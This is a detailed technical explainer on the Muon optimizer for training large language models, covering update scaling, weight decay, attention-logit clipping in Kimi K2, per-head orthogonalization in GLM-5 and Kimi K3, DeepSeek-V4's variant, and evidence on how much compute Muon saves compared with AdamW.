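Bernstein's factor is the one in the spectral condition. Jordan's is twice as large for the 1024 × 4096 matrix, and it stays twice as large when all widths double. The condition allows constant factors, so both satisfy the condition on the update with a learning rate that doesn't depend on width.

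Moonshot's factor is instead meant to make Muon's typical change per weight match AdamW's. If all of UVᵀ's singular values are 1, its squared entries add up to the smaller of its two dimensions. Dividing by the number of entries and taking the square root gives an RMS of 1/√max(fan-out, fan-in), or 1/64 for both of the smaller matrices in the table. Liu and colleagues observed that the RMS of AdamW's update, before multiplying by the learning rate, is usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying 1/64 by Moonshot's factor for these matrices, 12.8, gives 0.2. Developers can then use the learning rate and weight decay they already tuned for AdamW with both optimizers.

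Doubling every width raises Moonshot's factor by √2, so the update meets the spectral condition only if the learning rate falls like 1/√width, as Zheng and colleagues derived. The muP rate for AdamW falls like 1/width, which is too fast. If a developer uses that rate and quadruples the width, the rate drops to a quarter and the factor doubles, so the step is half as large as it should be. The formula that Zhou and colleagues fitted to AdamW runs comes closer to the required scaling. At fixed depth, the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, so the best rate it gives falls like width^(−0.44). Quadrupling the width would then make the step only about 9% too large.

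Experiments broadly agree with this arithmetic. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) compared several scaling rules and found that the best learning rate stayed the same across widths only with a factor of √(fan-out/fan-in). It shifted with Moonshot's factor and with a factor of 1/fan-in. The 1/fan-in rule is correct for Adam, but Muon already fixes the spectral norm of its step, so also dividing by the width makes the step too small.

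Moonshot nevertheless reported good results with learning rates taken from AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer* suggests this may be because Moonshot increased the batch size, training length and number of layers along with the width, and the muP rule may not hold when all of these change together. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* calls the right scaling for Muon "unsettled". It hypothesizes that the spectral rule suits early training and a learning rate proportional to 1/√width suits later training, in which case no single rule would be best throughout.

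### The size of the weights

The spectral condition applies to both the weights and the updates. Muon controls the updates by construction. With Bernstein's factor, and leaving aside weight decay, the spectral norm of each step is between 0.68 and 1.20 times η·√(fan-out/fan-in), whatever the gradient was. But orthogonalization doesn't limit the total change in the weights over many steps.

The original Muon had no weight decay. When Liu and colleagues scaled it up, the weights and the layers' outputs kept growing until they exceeded the range that 16-bit numbers represent with high precision. In a test with an 800-million-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon without decay learned faster at first, but Muon with decay reached a lower final loss than either Muon without decay or AdamW.

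Weight decay limits the norm of the weights because it removes a fixed fraction of them, while the size of the update stays constant. Let b be the largest spectral norm that the rescaled matrix X can have. One step then gives

‖W_new‖ₒₚ ≤ (1 − η·λ)·‖W‖ₒₚ + η·b

Subtracting b/λ from both sides gives

‖W_new‖ₒₚ − b/λ ≤ (1 − η·λ)·(‖W‖ₒₚ − b/λ)

If the norm starts above b/λ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − η·λ, and a norm that starts below b/λ never rises above it. *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* gives a short proof of this, which works for any norm as long as η·λ is at most 1. The learning rate η affects how quickly the excess shrinks but not the limit b/λ.

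In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, Chen, Li and Liu (2025) analysed Muon with weight decay λ, exact orthogonalization and no shape factor (b = 1), and showed that it implicitly minimizes the loss subject to ‖W‖ₒₚ ≤ 1/λ. Under assumptions that include a smooth loss and a suitably decreasing learning rate, the weights converge to points that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for this constrained problem, though these points need not be the best solution. Without weight decay, the constraint disappears.

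With λ = 0.1 and Jordan's or Bernstein's factor, weight decay limits the spectral norm of a square matrix to 10 at every width, or 12 allowing for the errors of Newton-Schulz iteration. The norm starts at about 2, so it can still grow five- or sixfold. With Moonshot's factor, the limit increases with width, and even with exact orthogonalization it is about 128 at width 4,096 and 181 at width 8,192. The spectral condition also requires the weights not to become too small, but weight decay sets no lower limit.

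Real weights probably stay far below 128, because reaching it would take thousands of steps in nearly the same direction. If the steps were unrelated, with Moonshot's factor, a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, decay would balance the updates when the entries had an RMS of 0.2·√(η/(2λ)), or about 0.008. A random 4096 × 4096 matrix with entries of that size has a spectral norm of about 1. This estimate is too low for real training because momentum makes successive steps similar. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) measured a persistent correlation between the weights and Muon's updates, which this calculation leaves out.

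*Muown* (2026) gives some evidence that weight decay helps mainly by limiting the size of the weights. For ordinary Muon, λ = 0.1 was the best of the four values tested. But weight decay made only a marginal difference to the paper's own variant, which directly controls the norm of each row of the weight matrix.

Bernstein proposed a stricter approach in Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* (2025): constrain the weights as well as the updates. In this version, manifold Muon, every singular value of a weight matrix stays at 1, so a square matrix can only rotate or reflect its input. Each step has to satisfy

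AᵀW + WᵀA = 0

where A is the change in W. To first order, such a change keeps all the singular values at 1. The optimizer looks for the A of limited spectral norm that reduces the loss fastest, adds it to W, and then orthogonalizes W to remove the small remaining error. Finding A requires an inner loop with repeated orthogonalizations, so each step takes longer than with AdamW. A constant norm for the weights would make the relative size of every step predictable, which ordinary Muon cannot guarantee.

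Bernstein tested this weight-constrained version of Muon on a small network trained for three passes through CIFAR-10, where it reached higher training and test accuracy than AdamW. The comparison did not include ordinary Muon, so the gain may have come from orthogonalizing the updates rather than from constraining the weights. Zhao thinks forcing the rows or columns of a weight matrix to be perpendicular is too rigid, because a network may need correlated features, and so limits only the largest singular value. Bernstein also acknowledges that hard constraints like these may be the wrong way to control the weights.

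## Muon in trillion-parameter training: Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek

Jordan and colleagues had left open whether Muon would still work with more than 20 billion weights and a trillion tokens. In February 2025, Moonshot AI used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Five months later it released Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, used Muon for GLM-4.5 and, according to *GLM-5* (2026), for GLM-5.

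| Model | Developer | Published | Total weights | Weights active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | Moonshot AI | February 2025 | 16 billion | 3 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
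| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

All six are mixture-of-experts models with openly released weights. Two other technical reports, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), also list Muon as the main optimizer. None of this shows whether developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use Muon.

### Moonlight and the loan from AdamW

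Moonshot added AdamW's weight decay to the original Muon and adjusted the size of each matrix's update, according to *MuonAll* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning with Muon.

Muon needs weight decay because its steps don't shrink when the gradient does. With Moonshot's scale factor and a learning rate of 0.0003, each step changes a typical weight by 0.2 × 0.0003 = 0.00006. In a matrix of width 4,096, weights start at a typical size of about 0.016. If successive steps were unrelated, 100,000 of them would add up to about 0.019. Real steps partly repeat each other, so the weights would grow further. In Moonshot's tests, they grew until 16-bit arithmetic lost precision. Weight decay was already standard with AdamW, and Chen and colleagues explained why it works with Muon only afterwards.

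Adjusting Muon's update size lets developers reuse AdamW's settings. Jianlin Su, a co-author of the Moonlight paper, says in a blog post that this allowed Moonshot to apply Muon to language models quickly (*English (unofficial) translations of posts at kexue.fm*). However, *MuonAll* notes that Muon only matched AdamW when Moonshot fine-tuned a public pretrained model.

Mixture-of-experts models add a complication, because some experts receive far fewer tokens than others. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) found that Muon made it harder to spread tokens evenly across the experts in that layer. The researchers had expected Muon to weaken the feedback in which busy experts become busier, because it gives every expert a step of roughly the same spectral norm, however many tokens the expert received. AdamW takes smaller steps for a rarely used expert. That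 expert's gradient is a sum over few tokens, so it fluctuates a lot relative to its average, and AdamW divides the average by the typical size of recent gradients.

### Why attention logits can explode

Su writes that Moonshot ran into exploding attention logits when it tried Muon on models with more than 100 billion weights. *Kimi K2* shows the same problem in a smaller model, with 53 billion weights in total and 9 billion active. The largest logit quickly passed 1,000 when this model was trained with Moonlight's version of Muon.

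Attention logits are the raw scores with which a transformer compares tokens. It makes many such comparisons in parallel, in units called attention heads. In each head, a matrix W_q turns one token's activations x into a query, and a matrix W_k turns another token's activations y into a key. The logit for the pair is

(W_q·x)·(W_k·y)/√d

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive weights that add up to 1. The conversion is exponential, so a lead of 5 gives a token about 150 times the weight of its rival, and a lead of 100 gives it practically all the weight. In that case the head passes on information from a single token, and almost no gradient comes back to correct it. Another translation of Su's post, *QK Clip*, says that with luck this only wastes a head, but that it can also cause sudden jumps in the gradient or make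 training collapse.

From the definition of the spectral norm,

|logit| ≤ ‖W_q‖ₒₚ · ‖W_k‖ₒₚ · ‖x‖ · ‖y‖/√d

Normalization layers keep the lengths of x and y near √n, where n is the width of the model, so the two spectral norms are the only quantities on the right that can grow during training. Because they multiply, doubling both quadruples the bound. Su concludes that when logits explode, the spectral norms risk growing without limit.

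That is right for logits that keep growing, but a logit can reach 1,000 without large norms. At K2's width of 7,168, with d = 128, the bound is 634 times the product of the norms of W_q and W_k, so a product of 1.6 allows a logit of 1,000. Logits are normally far below the bound because most tokens don't point in the directions that the two matrices stretch most. Training adjusts W_q and W_k together and can align tokens with those directions.

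The theory in the earlier sections covers only part of the problem. Muon controls the spectral norm of each step, but the logits depend on the accumulated weights. Weight decay limits the weights, and Su's post credits it with preventing explosions to some extent. However, with Moonshot's scale factor and λ = 0.1, the spectral norm of a matrix of width 7,168 can still rise to about 169. The muP rule for attention divides by d instead of √d, but developers usually keep d fixed in wider models, so the rule would lower the logits by the same factor at every width.

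In Moonshot's experiments, the explosions were more frequent with Muon than with AdamW. *How QK-Clip Tames MaxLogit Explosions in Trillion‑Parameter LLMs* (besthub.dev), which repeats Su's argument, attributes this to the rank of the updates. Adam's updates tend to act mainly in a few directions, while Muon's act in all of them. Models trained with Muon also have more evenly spread singular values, and the article says this correlates with the instability. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it.

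### QK-Clip in Kimi K2

Moonshot considered two existing remedies. One squashes the logits into a fixed range before the softmax, but the query-key products that enter this step can still grow without limit. The other normalizes every query and key to a fixed length, which K2 could not do because it uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). To save memory, MLA stores one short compressed vector per token, and when the finished model generates text, it never computes the full keys that would need normalizing.

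Moonshot's own remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights instead. Each training step runs as follows:

1. While computing the loss, record the largest logit S of each head over the whole batch.
2. Update all the weights with Muon as usual.
3. For every head with S above 100, compute γ = 100/S.
4. Multiply that head's query and key weights by √γ each, so that their product shrinks by γ.

A head whose largest logit is 400 has γ = 0.25, so clipping halves its query and key weights, and the same inputs would now give a logit of about 100. Clipping doesn't change the loss or gradient of the current step. The next batch may still contain a pair of tokens with a logit above 100, which the next round of clipping would then correct.

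In MLA, all heads share the part of each key that encodes the token's position. Shrinking it for one head would also affect the others, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies the positional part of the query by the full γ. In the example, the head's own query and key parts are each halved and the positional part of the query is cut to a quarter, so both contributions to the logit fall to a quarter.

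Moonshot clips heads individually because only a few have exploding logits. According to the appendix of *Kimi K2*, 12.7% of the heads, or about 500 of 3,904 (61 layers of 64 heads), exceeded the threshold at least once in the first 70,000 steps. The largest logit in the model rose quickly to 100 and stayed there for roughly the first 30% of training. It then fell without being clipped, and QK-Clip was no longer triggered.

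MuonClip is Moonshot's name for the combination of Muon, weight decay, matched update sizes and QK-Clip. With it, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The run doesn't prove that QK-Clip was necessary, because nobody trained a second K2 without it. The evidence that it was necessary comes from the 53-billion-weight test. In smaller comparisons, the clipping did not make the loss worse.

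Su explains the problem in terms of spectral norms, and QK-Clip limits the weights, which Muon leaves uncontrolled. But QK-Clip acts when a measured logit exceeds 100, and that threshold does not come from the spectral condition. *Motif 3* adopts the method and describes a way to run it with little overhead. The attention code already tracks the largest logits to compute the softmax, so it only has to pass one number per head to the optimizer.

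### GLM-5 and a separate step for each head

Zhipu ran into a different problem with GLM-5, which also uses MLA. MLA stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 for grouped-query attention, an older design in which several heads share keys and values. In tests with Muon, MLA did worse than grouped-query attention. Zhipu closed part of the gap by changing which matrices Muon orthogonalizes.

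MLA uses matrices to expand a short compressed vector into the queries, keys or values of all heads. Each matrix has a block of rows for each head. GLM-4.5's recipe orthogonalized such matrices whole, while the new method, Muon Split, orthogonalizes each head's block separately.

For example, suppose that two heads each compute one output from the same single input, and that their gradients are 3 and 0.03. Together they form a matrix with two rows and one column, whose only singular value is the column's length. Orthogonalizing the matrix sets that length to 1, so the steps are about 1 and 0.01. If each head's matrix is orthogonalized separately, both steps are 1.

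The same thing happens in any matrix M that has more rows than columns. If M has full rank, substituting M = UΣVᵀ gives

UVᵀ = M · (MᵀM)^(−1/2)

The factor on the right is the same for every row, so if one head's gradient is a hundredth of another's in every entry, its step is also a hundredth as large. Muon therefore doesn't strengthen weak heads in a tall matrix, although it is supposed to strengthen weak directions.

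The table shows results from *GLM-5* on RACE (reading comprehension), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Attention | RACE | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| MLA | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA with Muon Split | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |

With Muon Split, MLA's deficit relative to grouped-query attention disappears on RACE and shrinks by about two thirds on BBH and HumanEval, but it grows on GSM8K. These scores only partly support Zhipu's conclusion that Muon Split brings MLA level with grouped-query attention.

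Zhipu also reports that GLM-5's attention logits stayed stable throughout pretraining without any clipping. The scale factor may be part of the reason. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's settings, for example, give a query matrix with 1,024 inputs and 64 heads of 512 outputs each, or 32,768 rows in total. Moonshot's factor, 0.2·√max(fan-out, fan-in), is 36 for the full matrix, so a head whose gradient dominates the others can take a step with a spectral norm close to 36 times the learning rate. Splitting the matrix by head gives matrices of only 512 × 1,024, which lowers the factor to 6.4 and the largest possible step to 6.4 times the learning rate. This explanation assumes that GLM-5 scales its updates as Moonshot does.

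Muon Split fits the theory well. The modular norm assigns a norm to each part of a network according to what that part computes, and an attention head is a natural part because attention never combines the queries of different heads. Jordan and colleagues had already separated queries, keys and values. But Zhipu presents the method as a way to close a gap in test scores rather than as something derived from a norm.

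### DeepSeek-V4's more exact version

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the largest of these models until Kimi K3. DeepSeek used AdamW for the word vectors, the output layer, the normalization weights and a few small parameters, and Muon for everything else. It also changed the Newton-Schulz iteration, how attention logits are handled and how the work is spread over chips.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes ten iterations in two stages. The first eight use Jordan's polynomial, which leaves the singular values between about 0.68 and 1.20. The last two use the simpler polynomial from the previous section, 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, which brings values near 1 much closer to 1. For example, they take 0.68 to 0.961 and then 1.001, and 1.20 to 1.052 and then 1.002. In exact arithmetic, every singular value that starts above about 0.00004 ends within 0.2% of 1.

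This brings the step closer to UVᵀ, the exact solution to the steepest-descent problem. Orthogonalization still adds little computation because DeepSeek's batches are so large. V4-Flash, the smaller model, uses 75.5 million tokens per batch for most of its training. Each token goes to 6 of 256 routed experts, so each expert receives about 1.77 million tokens on average. The smaller dimension of each expert matrix is 2,048. By the formula in the previous section, doubled for ten iterations, orthogonalization adds at most 10 · 2,048/1,770,000, or 1.2%, to the arithmetic for the experts.

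DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip because V4 can normalize queries and keys just before comparing them, the standard remedy that K2's design had ruled out. V4 can do this because its attention stores compressed entries that serve directly as keys. A normalized vector with 512 components has length √512. With the usual division by √d, and ignoring any learned scale factors, no logit can exceed 512/√512, or about 23, however large the weight matrices become. DeepSeek credits Muon with greater stability, though its report also has a subsection on mitigating training instability.

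The remaining difficulty is engineering. Muon needs whole matrices, but large training runs normally split them across chips. *Dion* used the published set-up for Llama 3 405B to estimate that computation would be the bottleneck with the distributed version of Muon available in early 2025, even if communication between chips took no time.

DeepSeek's solution is to assign whole matrices to chips. For the layers that every token uses, a packing algorithm balances the load so that no chip handles more than five matrices. Padding the uneven loads to equal size typically adds less than 10% to memory use. If there are more chips than this scheme can use, the extra groups of chips repeat the same calculation, which adds redundant computation but saves memory. The experts are easier to distribute because there are enough of them to spread evenly without splitting any matrix. DeepSeek also sends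 the experts' gradients between chips in 16-bit format, which halves the traffic.

### Kimi K3 and the evidence on splitting heads

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 175 times as many as Moonlight had 17 months earlier. Kimi's announcement says K3's optimizer, Per-Head Muon, treats attention heads independently "for more adaptive learning at scale". A summary of the technical report says it splits the momentum matrices along the head dimension and runs Newton-Schulz iteration on each block, so it appears to be essentially the same idea as Muon Split.

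It is hard to say how much Per-Head Muon contributed. The announcement attributes stable and efficient training to it and three other changes, which affect expert balancing, the activation function and the attention layers. The abstract of Kimi's technical report, from 27 July 2026, reports a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over K2, but that figure covers the new architecture, training methods and data combined.

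K3 also has fewer layers in which attention logits can explode. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) counts 93 layers, of which 24 use MLA. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which updates a running memory instead of comparing every pair of tokens through a softmax. In K2, all 61 layers used MLA.

Other developers have tested splitting by head more directly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies it to queries and keys and reports that it outperforms ordinary Muon. The explanation is again that ordinary Muon rescales all heads with one shared matrix, while the head-wise version computes a separate matrix for each head. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* found that splitting by head improved both the loss and the benchmark scores. However, the training software had stored queries, keys and values in one matrix, so part of the gain may come from separating these three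 rather than from separating the heads. For the gates that control the attention output, AdamW did as well as Muon or slightly better.

*Dion3* (2026) reports the opposite. The team thought splitting by head was principled, but when they tried it on all four attention matrices, the loss was higher throughout training, so they dropped it.

The shapes of the matrices may explain the disagreement. The matrices in the *Dion3* test were square before splitting. An exactly orthogonalized square matrix has perpendicular rows of length 1, so every head already gets a full-sized step, even if its gradient is weak. Splitting then only removes the requirement that the steps of different heads be perpendicular to each other. In MLA and in DeepSeek's attention, the matrices are much taller than they are wide, and splitting gives larger steps to heads that would otherwise barely move. If this explanation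 is right, splitting should help most where a short compressed vector feeds many heads. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) studies an intermediate option, orthogonalizing groups of heads together, and lets the developer choose the group size.

### Spectral direction, AdamW's step size

Moonlight, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with orthogonalized momentum, so their steps follow the direction of steepest descent under the spectral norm. None of them uses the matching rule for step size, √(fan-out/fan-in). Moonshot scales each update so that its typical entry is 0.2, and DeepSeek uses 0.18. Moonshot and *DeepSeek-V4* both explain that this scaling lets the developers reuse their AdamW settings.

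The two rules set different relative step sizes for the matrices within a model, so adjusting a single learning rate can't make the rules equivalent. Each expert in K2 takes in 7,168 numbers, works internally with 2,048, and returns 7,168. Moonshot's factor is 16.9 for both the incoming and outgoing matrices. The spectral rule gives 0.53 for the incoming matrices and 1.87 for the outgoing one, so the outgoing matrix would take steps 3.5 times as large as the incoming ones.

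The main advantage of the spectral rule is that a learning rate tuned on a narrow model also works on a wide one. This matters less to a developer who already has a tested way of choosing AdamW's learning rate at full size, so that developer's choice of rule is weak evidence about which rule trains better.

DeepSeek has since reduced AdamW's role further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* no longer uses Adam for the word vectors, the output layer and some large lookup tables. It updates them using momentum followed by Sinkhorn balancing, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix to even them out. DeepSeek reports that this method works better than Adam and, like Muon, stores only one running value per weight. The method also resembles the duality map for word vectors, which rescales each token's column to the same size. DeepSeek still multiplies the learning rate by a constant to make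 these updates as large as Adam's would have been.

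## How much compute Muon saves

Estimates of how much compute Muon saves come mostly from smaller models, because training a trillion-weight model twice, once with Muon and once with AdamW, would be too expensive. They range from about a tenth to half. The estimates differ partly because of how well AdamW was tuned, since a badly tuned AdamW makes Muon's savings look larger.

### What a speedup measures

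Researchers usually pick a loss and compare what each optimizer needs to reach it:

speedup = (compute AdamW needs) / (compute Muon needs)

If training the same model takes 140 billion tokens with AdamW and 100 billion with Muon, the speedup is 1.4 and Muon saves 29% of the compute. A speedup of 2 would save half.

Compute can be measured in steps, tokens, arithmetic or time. If two optimizers use the same batch size, comparing their steps gives the same ratio as comparing their tokens. If Muon uses batches twice as large, it takes half as many steps for the same tokens without saving any arithmetic. Most studies count tokens, or the arithmetic for computing the loss and its gradient, and leave out the arithmetic for orthogonalization. Clock time includes orthogonalization and also depends on how well the software spreads the work over the chips.

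Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, by Shikai Qiu and colleagues, points out that a language model's loss can fall as slowly as compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and a 1.1× speedup corresponds to a loss only 0.5% lower. A slightly wrong learning rate can hide or create a difference of that size.

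### Estimates of 1.5 to 2

Liu and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW in their Moonlight paper, using models of 400 million to 1.5 billion weights, and found Muon about twice as compute-efficient. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) similarly reports that Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's compute to reach any given loss. Both studies used Moonshot's scale factor, which lets Muon reuse AdamW's settings.

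*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives a lower figure for mixture-of-experts models. The researchers plotted the best loss each optimizer had reached against the compute used, then fitted a power law to each set of points. The exponents were almost identical, at about 0.05, so the speedup was nearly the same throughout the range. At a loss of 2.635, the speedup was 1.55×, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63. The interval was calculated by refitting the curves to random resamples of the points, so it accounts for scatter among the runs but would not account for the bias if every AdamW run had a poor learning rate.

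### The weak-baseline problem

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, list seven other optimizers whose developers had also claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW. They suspected that the AdamW baselines were poorly tuned. Many of these papers used AdamW settings copied from GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights by changing only the learning rate. In their search, the best rate for a 130-million-weight model was 0.008, about 13 times GPT-3's.

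They therefore tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with the same procedure. Starting from published settings, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They tuned models of up to 520 million weights this way, then fitted curves to predict the best settings for a model with 1.2 billion. They also fitted AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match each of the other optimizers.

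No optimizer had a speedup over AdamW above 1.4. Muon's speedup shrank with model size, from 1.3–1.4 for the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. After training on 193 billion tokens, the 1.2-billion-weight models averaged 66.98% with Muon and 67.15% with AdamW on ten benchmarks. Wen and colleagues then fitted a curve to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights and about 20 training tokens per weight. This is weak evidence, because 16 runs are few and a 7-billion-weight model is nearly six times as large as any in the study. If the trend did continue, Moonshot and DeepSeek would have chosen the slower optimizer.

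Wen and colleagues also object to comparing optimizers partway through training, which they say Liu and colleagues did. The loss curves of two optimizers can cross as developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *CMuon*, describe a similar problem in image generation, where Muon in earlier work converged about twice as fast as AdamW at first but often only matched its final image quality. They attribute this to software that stores several unrelated matrices as one. Orthogonalizing the matrices separately gave a roughly twofold speedup that lasted to the end of training.

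### Why the gain shrinks in one study and not in another

Qiu and colleagues used the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues, with models that had 190 million to 1.4 billion weights by their count. Muon's speedup stayed near 1.4 at every size. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model, then used scaling rules to choose the settings for the larger ones. Muon's learning rate followed the spectral condition, so it stayed constant for the hidden layers. Weight decay per step was inversely proportional to width.

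The second rule is easy to miss. According to the instructions published with Muon's code, only the learning rate and weight decay need tuning, and the learning rate should already have muP scaling built in. But each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay setting. When the width quadruples, AdamW's η falls to a quarter, so ηλ does too, even if λ stays at 0.1. Muon's η stays the same, so λ has to fall from 0.1 to 0.025 instead. A developer who leaves λ at 0.1 for both optimizers happens to get the right decay with AdamW but gets four times the right amount with Muon.

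In Qiu and colleagues' tests, Muon's advantage disappeared quickly as models grew when they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant. It also fell below a factor of 1.1 at 1.4 billion weights when they made the learning rate and the decay per step, ηλ, inversely proportional to width, a rule that works for AdamW. Scaling these settings poorly can therefore produce a decline like the one Wen and colleagues found.

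It is less clear whether fixed weight decay had this effect in their study. They concluded that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning for each model size, so they left its weight decay fixed. For AdamW, they retuned four settings, including weight decay. They also checked their predictions with a full search at 1.2 billion weights, but only for AdamW. However, they treated a setting as fixed only if a single value came within 0.0064 of the best loss at every size up to 520 million weights. At a loss near 3, that gap is about 0.2% of the loss, equivalent to about 4% of the compute. Fixed weight decay can therefore explain little of the decline up to 520 million weights, though it may explain more at 1.2 billion.

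Poor tuning of AdamW is unlikely to explain the higher figure, because Qiu and colleagues also tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay of their larger models, and none of these changes helped any of the optimizers. Their result is the better guide to what well-scaled Muon can do at about a billion weights, but it doesn't show that the speedup stays at 1.4 for models a thousand times larger.

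The best model size also depends on the optimizer. On the same web text, Qiu and colleagues found that the best ratio of training tokens to weights was 9.6 for Adam and 7.4 for Muon. For a fixed amount of arithmetic, the best model for Muon is therefore about 14% larger than the best model for Adam and is trained on 12% fewer tokens. A comparison that uses the same model and data for both optimizers leaves out this adjustment.

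### Larger batches favour Muon

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, a study by Essential AI, compared Muon with AdamW on models of up to 4 billion weights. According to the summary in *MuonAll*, Muon reached a target loss sooner on the same number of chips and needed fewer tokens to reach a similar loss in the same time. The study of latent attention found that the ratio of tokens AdamW needed to tokens Muon needed grew with batch size, and it describes its results as consistent with Essential AI's.

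Batch size may also explain why two relatives of AdamW beat Muon in a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues. Wen and colleagues point out that the benchmark's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, whereas their own runs used at least 400,000. Large developers use batches of many millions of tokens. Qiu and colleagues used batches of only about 130,000 tokens, so they expect their figure of 1.4 to be a lower bound.

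The largest comparison is *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA. It trained mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens and models with 72 billion weights on 1 trillion. On the 72-billion-weight model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches twice as large as AdamW's 25 million tokens, and so took roughly half as many steps. A developer with enough chips can process a larger batch in about the same time, so halving the steps can shorten a run considerably even if it uses the same number of tokens. Enlarging AdamW's batches made its training less stable and less efficient.

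| 72-billion-weight model | AdamW, 25 million tokens per batch | Muon, 50 million tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding average | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense average | 82.7 | 83.3 |

The scores are mixed, and the two runs differed in more than the optimizer. The Muon run started with small batches and enlarged them in stages, while the AdamW baseline did not. Khona and colleagues also set Muon's learning rate by matching the typical size of AdamW's updates instead of searching for the best rate for each optimizer.

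A comparison by the Chinese company Meituan has a similar weakness, because all runs shared the same learning rate and batch size. In *MONA*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 68-billion-weight model on 700 billion tokens with each optimizer. They report averages of 44.8% for Muon and 43.8% for AdamW on nine benchmarks. These large experiments make it unlikely that Muon falls behind AdamW above a billion weights, as the extrapolation to 7 billion predicted it would, but they don't measure how much compute Muon saves.

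### A public benchmark, and two rivals

In a contest, anyone can improve a weak baseline. The NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon set its first records, had a separate track for optimizers in 2026. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company whose software agents have competed in that track, the rules fix the data and the architecture of the 124-million-weight model, and entrants try to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible.

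The benchmark's *Leaderboard* shows an AdamW baseline of 5,625 steps on 26 April 2026, and Muon baselines of 3,500 and 3,600. The better Muon figure gives a speedup of 1.61. In June, retuning lowered Muon's baseline from 3,325 steps to 3,250. This raises the speedup over the April AdamW baseline to 1.73, with about 0.12 of it coming from work on Muon after April. These figures don't measure how much the same effort would have improved AdamW. Such tuning is getting easier, at least for small models. Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs and were good at searching for settings and combining known methods, but they produced few new ideas.

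Other optimizers besides AdamW are also worth comparing with Muon. In *Clarifying Shampoo*, Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in controlled experiments that Shampoo needs fewer tokens than Muon. They liken Shampoo's advantage over Muon to Adam's advantage over Signum, which is sign descent with momentum.

Shampoo is harder to set up. The original method raises its two matrices to the power −1/4, but later researchers got better results with −1/2. SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, uses those matrices to choose new axes for the gradient and then runs Adam along them. Its reference code updates the axes only every ten steps or so and leaves out the newest gradient. Khona and colleagues found that this caused only temporary oscillations in a 621-million-weight model but made training diverge at 8 billion weights. Updating the axes at every step with the current gradient solved the problem.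 With another change to how it estimates the two matrices, SOAP had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of training.

Wen and colleagues also found that SOAP outperformed Muon when they trained small models on at least eight times the usual amount of data, so Muon probably isn't the most data-efficient optimizer. But Muon needs less memory than AdamW, while SOAP needs much more, and Muon has fewer settings to tune.

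### From fewer tokens to less time

Muon's steps take longer, so the speedup in time is the speedup in tokens divided by the slowdown per step. If each step takes 10% longer, a 1.4x speedup in tokens becomes a 1.27x speedup in time, and 1.1x becomes 1.0x. Comparisons at equal numbers of steps don't account for this. In *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle acknowledges this problem with their own earlier test.

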